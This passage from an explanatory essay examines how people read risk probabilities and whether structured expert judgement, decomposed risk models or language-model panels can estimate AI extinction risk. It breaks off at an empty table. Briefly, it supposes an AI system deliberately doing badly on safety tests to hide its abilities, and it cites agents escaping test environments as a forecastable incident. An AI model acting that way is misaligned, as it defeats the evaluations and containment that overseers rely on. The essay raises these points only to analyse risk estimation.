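Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found a similar pattern in an older experiment on a very different subject. They recruited 191 people, most of them students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. Each person read 32 short descriptions of invented psychiatric patients and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone in the next three years. Half the group answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other half had extra options at the low end, down to "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and a single option for anything above 40%.

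| | 0–100% scale | Scale with small options |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 11% | 68% |
| Patients called dangerous | 37% | 31% |
| Patients the respondent would force into treatment | 49% | 40% |

The mean probability was almost three-quarters lower on the second scale, while the practical judgements changed much less. The two groups ranked the patients in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. The second scale's 40% ceiling explains part of the fall, because people using it could not distinguish a 50% probability from a 90% one. But it does not explain why two-thirds of the answers were 10% or below.

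Respondents seem to have picked a position on the scale and paid little attention to the number printed there. Most had a clear cut-off above which they called a patient dangerous. The median cut-off was 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, each about 60% of the way up its scale. This supports the idea that the institute's respondents meant "very unlikely" and expressed it using whatever numbers were on the form.

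Professional experience does not remove the effect. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, sent summaries of real cases to all 1,487 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists, and 409 replied. Clinicians whose scale had finer divisions among the small probabilities also gave lower estimates. Teaching them to make such judgements did not eliminate the difference. These clinicians assess dangerous patients for a living, so AI experts may not be immune either.

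The students' answers also suggest how the same p(doom) could sound trivial to one listener and terrifying to another. When students had rated a patient at 10%, those using the 0–100% scale called the patient dangerous 1% of the time, while those using the scale with small options did so 25% of the time. A newspaper reader who thinks of 10% as near the bottom of a 0–100 scale may conclude that things will most likely be fine. In the plane story, the same 10% falls on a scale where one crash in a million flights is already a matter of concern. But the students chose their own numbers rather than reading someone else's, so applying their answers to listeners is a guess.

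### What does a 30% chance of rain refer to?

Listeners also have to decide what the percentage refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in the autumn of 2002. Respondents were offered three meanings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the last, which is what meteorologists mean, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The Europeans most often chose "30% of the time", and most often rated the correct answer the least appropriate.

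Other American audiences do not always read forecasts as well as the New Yorkers did. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) reports that many people took a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the day. Most people in Amsterdam misread chances of rain even though Dutch forecasters had been publishing them since 1975. Across all five cities, people who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2).

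When Gigerenzer and his colleagues let people explain a 30% chance of rain in their own words, some gave meanings that meteorologists would not have anticipated. Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you looked up and saw 100 clouds, 30 of them would be black. Very few people misunderstood the arithmetic, and most could correctly restate 30% as three in ten or as odds of seven to three against.

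The answer options may have caused some of the confusion. When A. H. Murphy and three colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, a similar question in 1980, only 3% chose the "time" meaning and 3% the "area" meaning. Most of the others thought the forecast meant rain somewhere in the area, when it meant rain at any given point. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the 1980 study's longer, more careful wording may explain the difference, as may its sample of mostly college students.

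Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who understood it said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56%. The average threshold was 54% for those who thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 51% for those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. So people can misunderstand what a probability refers to and still act sensibly.

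The mistake matters more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. Many became anxious. He later began saying that three to five of every ten people he prescribed it to had such a problem, which seemed to put patients more at ease. Many had taken the percentage to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

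People could misread extinction probabilities in similar ways. They could take a "10% chance that AI kills everyone" to mean that AI will kill 10% of people, much as some pedestrians expected rain in 30% of the region. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a catastrophe, an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, makes this mistake easy because its experts also gave such an event a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid. Other people might think that one in ten AI researchers expects extinction, as some pedestrians thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Nobody appears to have measured how common either mistake is.

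Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow would explain that it rains the next day three out of every ten times meteorologists make this prediction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, gives the same advice. It recommends replacing "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves readers unable to tell who the 10% are, with "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

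Hubinger could not fix his sentence this way, because his 10% has no agreed reference class. A young woman in Athens offered the nearest substitute when she explained the rain forecast: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A researcher could talk about ten out of 100 possible futures. That would rule out the idea that 10% of people die, but it might also suggest that somebody had counted the futures.

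### Twenty patients out of a hundred

Counts also frighten people more than percentages do, at least in psychiatry. In the survey of forensic clinicians, Slovic and colleagues found that respondents judged a patient much more dangerous when the risk was given as a relative frequency than as a comparable probability. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, reports that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies evoke more frightening images, in this case twenty violent people rather than one person who will probably harm nobody.

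Clinicians who were asked to estimate a frequency gave lower estimates than those asked for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents also gave lower answers in the "1 in X" format, although the examples used may explain that. So an audience could be more alarmed by "1 in 10" than by "10%", even though the same people would have given a lower estimate if asked for odds.

The plane story similarly turns a percentage into a picture of a crash. Harari and his co-authors kept the survey's 10%, but the clinicians' reactions suggest that an audience would find it more frightening as a story than as a bare figure, even if they understood the probability correctly.

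Format does not always matter, though. *Risk communication in clinical trials* gave arthritis and cancer patients information about a trial in one of three forms and asked if they would join. After the first card, 29 of 82 patients who read frequencies were willing, compared with 26 of 80 who read percentages and 28 of 78 who read verbal descriptions. After a second card, willingness rose to between 44% and 51%, and again the groups did not differ significantly. With about 80 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but not one that changed most people's decisions.

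Using words instead of numbers would not solve the problem either. Governments and scientific bodies often publish lists that tie words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, hoping that everyone will read the words the same way. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this approach on 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations agreed better with such a list when they saw numbers, alone or beside the words, than when they saw only words. Readers who saw numbers were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones, and adding words to the numbers did not help further. Slovic and Monahan cite an earlier medical study in which people gave much lower probabilities to "rare" complications of surgery when their response scale included small probabilities.

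### Does an expert's number imply a calculation?

All these experiments concern how people understand a number, but they leave open where people think it came from. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) addresses that question in response to a familiar exchange on social media. An employee of an AI company says there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. A critic accuses the employee of pretending to have a hard scientific model. A defender answers that a probability is only a report of the speaker's state of mind.

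Valentine thinks the defender is right about what the employee means, but that the critic has a point about what the public hears. Most people consider AI researchers experts on AI. The probabilities they usually get from experts, such as the chance of rain, the odds of surviving an operation or the result of a poll, mostly come from a well-understood procedure. So they assume the 20% did too, and adjust their beliefs further than they would for a guess.

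He compares this to a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust. You later learn that the adviser just guessed. You would probably be angry, even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure, because you had relied on calculations the adviser never did.

Valentine cites no experiments, but the rain survey gives him some support. When people weren't told what the forecast's 30% referred to, they supplied their own explanation, and some even invented a procedure, imagining that ten meteorologists had been polled. The same survey suggests that his first example is weaker than he supposes. Gigerenzer and his co-authors quote two meteorologists at the University of Hamburg, who wrote that a chance of rain was in most cases "only a subjective estimate of the consulting meteorologist". In Greece, where forecasters rarely gave numerical probabilities, several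 of them would sometimes argue about the forecast until just before the broadcast and then reach a consensus.

So the public sometimes relied on a judgement when planning a picnic. This did little harm, because people find out the next day whether it rained, and they would soon complain if a forecaster's 30% days were nearly always wet. Listeners can reasonably assume that somebody checks rain forecasts against the weather, however the forecasts were made. They would be wrong to assume this about a p(doom), so Valentine's complaint still holds if "track record" replaces "procedure".

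The experiments with scales suggest the opposite. If people use percentages as rough marks for "low" and "high" when they speak, they may hear other people's percentages the same way. Valentine says that among his fellow rationalists, who like to put numbers on beliefs, a 20% chance of AI killing everyone means something close to "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Members of the public might hear much the same thing, without imagining any calculation behind it. Critics such as Wright, who called p(doom) a hunch presented as a statistic, have not been misled themselves. People who make this complaint usually worry about how others will interpret the number.

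No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people interpret a p(doom) the way they do a crash rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for their own estimates, and the survey at the Harvard event measured how such estimates changed after a talk. Lester Holt said "Leave me at the gate!" in response to the plane story, so his remark doesn't show how he would have reacted to the 10% figure alone.

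Such a test would not be difficult to run. Everyone would read that a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%. One group would read nothing more. A second would also read that she calculated the figure from records of past failures, and a third that it was her personal judgement and that no such records exist. Each group would then say what they thought the 10% was based on and give their own estimate of the chance of extinction. If Valentine is right, the first group should answer like the second. A fourth group could read the claim with "I personally think" in front of it, as Hubinger wrote it, to test whether those words make people treat the number as an opinion.

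## Can Cooke's classical model be applied to AI extinction?

People who treat a p(doom) as a tested forecast assume that somebody has checked the forecaster's earlier answers. Structured expert judgement, which collects expert estimates through a fixed, documented protocol, can include such a check. The best-known protocol that does is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke described in a 1991 book. Experts first answer test questions about uncertain quantities in their field. An analyst then compares their answers with the true values and gives the experts who did best the most influence over the final estimate.

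In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission used the method to study how uncertain the consequences of a reactor accident were. Analysts have since applied it to volcanoes, airport safety, melting ice sheets and the arrival of Asian carp in Lake Erie, all subjects with little data. No published study appears to have applied it to AI extinction.

### How experts earn their weight

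Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. A study runs as follows:

1. An analyst chooses a panel of experts.
2. The analyst writes seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the experts do not.
3. For every seed question, and for every target question that the study is really about, each expert states three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. Statisticians call these values the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
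4. The analyst uses the seed questions to score each expert on calibration and on information, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
5. The analyst turns the two scores into a weight for each expert.
6. For each target question, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The calibration score works by sorting the true answers into bins. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, the truth should fall into those bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, so we write p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the shares of true answers that actually fell into each bin over N seed questions. The mismatch between s and p is

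2N × Σ s·ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. The mismatch is zero if the shares are exactly right, and it grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by luck. If the seed questions are independent and there are enough of them, this mismatch follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's calibration score is a p-value calculated from that distribution, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as hers. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for her mismatch.

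An expert could score well on calibration alone by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also scores information. For each seed, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true answer and all the experts' quantiles, and extends it a little at both ends. An expert's information on that seed is Σ p·ln(p/r), summed over her bins, where r is the share of the extended range that each bin covers. (This version is for an ordinary scale, but analysts use a logarithmic scale for some quantities.) Her information score is the average over all the seeds.

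An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score, but is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting weighted average on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest product of the two scores.

### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a range of 0 to 100. For every question, the cautious expert gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80, and the confident expert gives 45, 50 and 55. All ten true answers lie between 20 and 80, but six lie outside the range 45 to 55.

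| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 2.11 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.125 | 0.003 |

For the cautious expert, s is 0.5 in each of the two middle bins, so her mismatch is 20 × 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 2.11. A perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large about 55% of the time. The confident expert's mismatch is 20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)), or 15.01. A perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large in about two of every thousand tests.

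The confident expert's answers are nearly eight times as informative as the other expert's, but her calibration is 300 times worse. Without a cut-off, she would get about 2.5% of the two experts' combined weight. Normally, the cut-off would exclude her and she would get no weight.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

Many real experts do as badly as the confident one. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts in total and 7 to 21 seed questions per study. Three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Most were specialists answering questions close to their own work, which is a good reason to test experts before trusting their ranges.

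It is harder to show that weighting experts by their scores works better than weighting them equally, which means taking a plain average of their distributions. Cooke lists the product of calibration and information under both systems for 21 studies, and performance weights did better in all of them. In a groundwater study the product was 2.11 with performance weights and 0.16 with equal weights, although the two nearly tied in a study of how radioactive material moves through soil. But these results are biased toward performance weights, because they come from the same seed questions that the analysts used to set the weights.

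Cross-validation is a fairer check because the analyst sets the weights using some of the seeds and tests the weighted average on the rest. Cooke's supplement to a 2017 cross-validation paper by Colson and Cooke gives results for two studies, one on the volcano Vesuvius and one labelled "Pbearl". The last column is an average over many ways of splitting the seeds, so it isn't exactly the product of the two columns before it.

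| Study | Weights | Calibration | Information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pbearl | performance | 0.149 | 0.617 | 0.072 |
| Pbearl | equal | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.046 |
| Vesuvius | performance | 0.277 | 1.176 | 0.231 |
| Vesuvius | equal | 0.520 | 0.756 | 0.380 |

In both studies, performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights, but their calibration scores were only about half as high. The combined score was higher for performance weights in one study and for equal weights in the other. An earlier analysis by Flandoli and colleagues had found that performance weights did better in both. Cooke reports that their code chose the weights incorrectly, and the corrected figures for Vesuvius are unfavourable to his own method.

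Two studies are too few to settle whether the classical model outperforms equal weights, and larger comparisons have not resolved the dispute. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) summarises two of these larger comparisons. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that the classical model gave more informative but less well calibrated answers than equal weights. Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two performed similarly. Cooke disputes an earlier paper by Lin and Cheng because its scores for his studies differ greatly from his own.

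Studies agree more consistently that groups beat individuals. Lin and Cheng found that both kinds of average outperformed the single best expert. Williams and colleagues compared three methods of combining experts' judgments when planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease, and all three did better than the individual experts. SHELF, in which a facilitator helps the experts agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion, did best. These results are a reason to be wary of any one person's p(doom), whichever way of combining experts is best.

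Seed questions can also test formulas for averaging experts' estimates. The choice of formula matters a great deal when experts disagree as widely as they did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Cooke compared formulas on 33 studies carried out since 2006. Harmonic weighting had the best combined score in only four of them, and its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18. A panel of AI forecasters could run the same comparison on near-term questions, though a formula that worked for those might not work for extinction.

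### What the critics say

Clemen also objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, one that gives an expert her best expected score when she states her true beliefs. Cooke replied with a proof that the score is proper in the long run. As the number of seeds grows, an expert can maximise her expected score only by giving honest quantiles.

Ten seeds, however, are too few for the formula itself to make honesty the best policy. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated expert who answers ten independent seeds honestly will have an average calibration score of about 0.44. She could do better by guaranteeing one miss at each end, with an absurdly high range for one seed and an absurdly low range for another, and making her other eight ranges too wide to miss. If her medians for those eight are still honest, her average score rises to about 0.63. The wider ranges would normally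 lower her information score, but calibration affects the weight much more. An analyst would probably notice such crude cheating.

A short test is also weak evidence about an expert. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen thought the method probably needed more than ten seed questions to work well. Bolger and Rowe calculated that an analyst would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts. Few experts would answer that many questions, and different sets of ten or twenty questions can produce different weights.

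Calleo's October 2026 paper describes a newer problem. The p-value is correct only if the seeds are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise, such as a worldwide surge in terrorism, can then push many true answers into the same bin for every expert. About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05, but in Calleo's simulations with strongly related seeds, 14% did with ten seeds and 68% with a hundred. The error grew with more seeds because each new question mostly repeated the same surprise.

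Calleo then estimated how much this could affect the 45 published studies. If related seeds carry only half the information they seem to, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 falls from 75% to about 53%. More than 5% of the total weight moves between experts in 44% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight changes in 9% of them. In one study of political violence, 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones.

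Correcting the scores did not improve the forecasts in the simulations, though, and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for every expert, but the worst experts still got the least weight. Calleo also suggests keeping related seeds together in cross-validation, which would make the test fairer. If an analyst splits them at random, the same surprise affects both halves, so experts who happened to guess it right score well on both.

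### Writing seeds about AI

An analyst who wanted to use the classical model for AI extinction would have no trouble finding seed questions. AI moves fast enough to settle many forecasts within a year:

- **Capabilities.** What will be the highest score on a named benchmark in six months?
- **Incidents.** How many times will developers report that an AI agent got out of its test environment in the next quarter?
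- **Costs.** How much money will companies lose next year to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays?

These questions suit the method because each has a numerical answer that experts can give a range for. They are also about future events in the experts' own field, and specialists in the method prefer such questions to ones about the past or neighbouring fields.

But the answers to most of these seeds would depend on the overall speed of AI progress. If progress were faster than the panel expected, benchmark scores and probably incident counts would all be high, and an expert who had misjudged the speed would appear to be wrong on many separate questions. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions. Adding questions about unrelated subjects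 would help, but they would test knowledge less relevant to AI.

The target question causes more trouble because Cooke's experts give quantiles for a quantity, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. The analyst could instead ask how many people AI will kill by 2100. Suppose an expert's 95% quantile is one million deaths. The method then spreads the remaining 5% between one million and an upper limit of, say, eight billion. If the spread is even on an ordinary scale, the chance that AI kills more than 800 million people is about 4.5%. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold increase as an equal step, it is 1.3%. The analyst chooses the scale, so neither figure is the expert's opinion. Both scales would also give a near-zero chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive, even if the expert thinks that chance is 3%.

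It would be simpler to ask each expert for a single probability of extinction and use the seed questions only to set the weights. This could at least give a reason for choosing one average over another. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The combined figure would be about 5% if the worried group earned a quarter of the weight, and about 15% if it earned three-quarters. It would therefore depend almost entirely on how well each group had answered seed questions about other subjects.

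### Does skill at the seeds carry over?

Anyone who uses the classical model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. This is plausible when the two sets of questions are alike. A volcanologist who gives sensible ranges for past eruptions is probably worth listening to about the next one.

The gap is much wider for AI extinction. Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores by knowing the trends and following the industry. To estimate the chance of extinction, they also have to judge whether a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival, whether people could stop it, and what governments would do. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about the reference class, and a person on either side could predict benchmark scores well. Seed questions about benchmarks might also give both sides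 similar weights, since the Forecasting Research Institute found AI experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on short-range questions.

Skill does not carry over perfectly even between school subjects. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used a variant of Cooke's method to combine seven AI language models' answers to multiple-choice exams. They replaced the p-value with a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. On the harder of two exams, a plain average of the models' probabilities got 83.8% of the questions right. Weighting each model by its score over all subjects raised this to 87.0%, and weighting the models separately for each subject raised it slightly further, to 87.8%. However, the subjects all used the same kind of question, and every question had a known answer.

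An AI panel might also do so badly on the seed questions that its official estimate of the probability of extinction would be little more than one expert's. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the usual procedure gave one of them 98% of the weight.

The seed questions would be more useful for finding overconfidence. If six in ten of the true answers to questions about AI in the coming year fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, we should doubt her when she says the chance of extinction is certainly below 0.1%, or certainly above 90%. Good calibration on the seed questions would remove one reason to distrust her estimate of extinction risk, but it would give no direct evidence that the estimate is right.

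### No true probability to score against

Better seed questions could be more like the question about AI extinction, but they could not supply its missing answer. If a panel forecasts how far melting ice will raise the sea by 2100, someone can measure the rise in 2100 and see where it falls in the panel's range. No measurement will ever produce a number to compare with a panel's 4% chance of extinction by 2100.

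Humanity's survival to 2100 would be very weak evidence about which forecaster's estimate was better. Forecasters who put the probability of extinction by then at 4% and 0.1% give survival probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999. Survival would therefore shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.96, or about 1.04.

Cross-validation doesn't help either, because it only shows that weights based on some seed questions work on other seed questions. Reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in its tournament, substitutes other people's opinions for the missing answer about extinction, while the classical model substitutes the answers to other questions. Those answers are at least facts, but an analyst would have to explain why they are relevant to extinction.

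### Estimating the parts

Some researchers ask experts about the components of a disaster rather than the whole, as engineers do with a fault tree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues published a method of this kind in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) and tried it on cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does.

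Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make eight attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $24 million a year. Anyone who disputes the total can point to the input they think is wrong.

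To estimate how much AI changes each input, the researchers show experts a task from an AI benchmark and ask them to assume it is the hardest one that an AI system can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely criminals with that system would be to write working malware.

The experts answer using a version of the Delphi method, in which people give estimates separately, see or discuss each other's reasons, and then revise. The estimates are usually anonymous. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that anonymity is meant to reduce groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a similar step to bring assessors' most extreme estimates closer together.

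Delphi does not require testing the experts. The December 2025 models weight everyone's estimates equally, without using seed questions to set the weights. People who revise their estimates after a discussion may converge on the truth or on a shared mistake, and the procedure doesn't show which. The researchers did make one small check of a reviewer's attention by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three.

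*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports results for nine kinds of attack. Judging by the models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk from seven of these kinds. Nine experts took part in a full Delphi study of one attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

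This approach is attractive because people can check some of its parts. One of the models predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain type once AI can solve a whole benchmark, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens. The researchers also want to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. An analyst could use such results as seed questions for later panels, which would add the test of expertise that Delphi lacks.

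Murray and his co-authors say that their method should also apply to loss of control, the route by which most people in this debate expect AI to cause extinction. They have not tested it there, and several of their simplifications would matter much more there. Their models leave out paths to disaster that nobody thought of. The models cover about 12 months and are likely to understate risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, so the researchers recommend modelling such losses separately. Unlike cybercrime, loss of control also has no record from a world without AI to use as a starting point.

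Independence is a problem here too, because if an AI system deliberately did badly on its safety tests to hide its abilities, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such hidden abilities to outweigh every other input to a model that included it. Experts would have very little data for estimating that chance, so dividing extinction into parts would help identify the hardest judgement but would not make it much more accurate.

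### Language models as the panel

Human panels are slow and expensive. A single cyberattack model took up to a month of part-time work from each expert. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the experts with AI language models in *Scalable Delphi*. They told copies of a model to play five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst, and to estimate a quantity. Another copy can summarise the answers anonymously so that the simulated experts can revise them.

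Lorenz and Fritz first tested these panels on questions with known answers. They gave a panel the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score, and asked the panel to estimate it in a single round. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025, were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. When they also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the panels' accuracy disappeared, so it had depended on information the models already had about particular agents.

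The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Cooke's calibration test penalises this kind of overconfidence, but Lorenz and Fritz did not weight their artificial experts by performance.

Five roles played by one model also aren't equivalent to five independent experts. In one experiment, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 points after it. Estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 points after it. A panel made from one model may therefore appear close to agreement because its estimates mostly reflect a single opinion.

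Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's protocol to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were around 65. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all the studies they repeated, the artificial panels were closest to the human ones on questions near known data and diverged most on distant extrapolations. AI extinction is a very distant extrapolation, with no earlier cases to put in the briefing.

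Newer models may do better, and they could answer more seed questions than any human panel would tolerate. They could easily make even the 1,546 judgements that Bolger and Rowe asked for. The analyst would have to use events from after each model's training data ends, because the model might otherwise remember the answers. Such a test could establish precisely how well a model forecasts the next six months of AI. As with a human panel, though, skill at those forecasts would not establish that the model can estimate the chance of extinction.

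## How well calibrated are the forecasters?

No one can check a probability of extinction against the outcome. But people who estimate the risk from AI, and forecasters like them, have also given probabilities for elections, wars and AI test scores, and many of those questions have been resolved. We can therefore check how often the events they gave a 10% chance happened.

### Five hundred questions about world politics

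The best-known record comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that their team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. Thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

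IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2016 scored 0.4², or 0.16, because he stayed. If he had fallen, they would have scored 0.6², or 0.36. A person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

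The project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. This doesn't measure calibration, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 95%. Each year the project picked superforecasters from its top 2% of forecasters, and they stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% significantly reduced accuracy, so the exact percentages contained information.

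IARPA chose questions that could reveal forecasting skill. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the question writers aimed for events with a chance between 10% and 90%. They avoided questions that nearly everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. A p(doom) of 10% is at the bottom of the 10% to 90% range, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is far below it.

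### Four AI results that few people expected

In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked short-range questions alongside those about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results AI systems went on to achieve:

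| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was bound to be wrong about all of them. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

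Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore be due as much to enthusiasm about technology as to insight into AI.

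Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at roughly the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success is a poor guide to forecasting extinction, because a formula that assumes no change would be right every year before an extinction and wrong in the year it happened.

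The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. However, the groups differed so little in skill that 38 questions may be too few to reveal a modest link. So far, the tournament record supports neither the experts' 3% chance of extinction nor the superforecasters' 0.38%. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

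### Eighteen months of forecasts

AI progress has continued to beat most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the institute's expert panel:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
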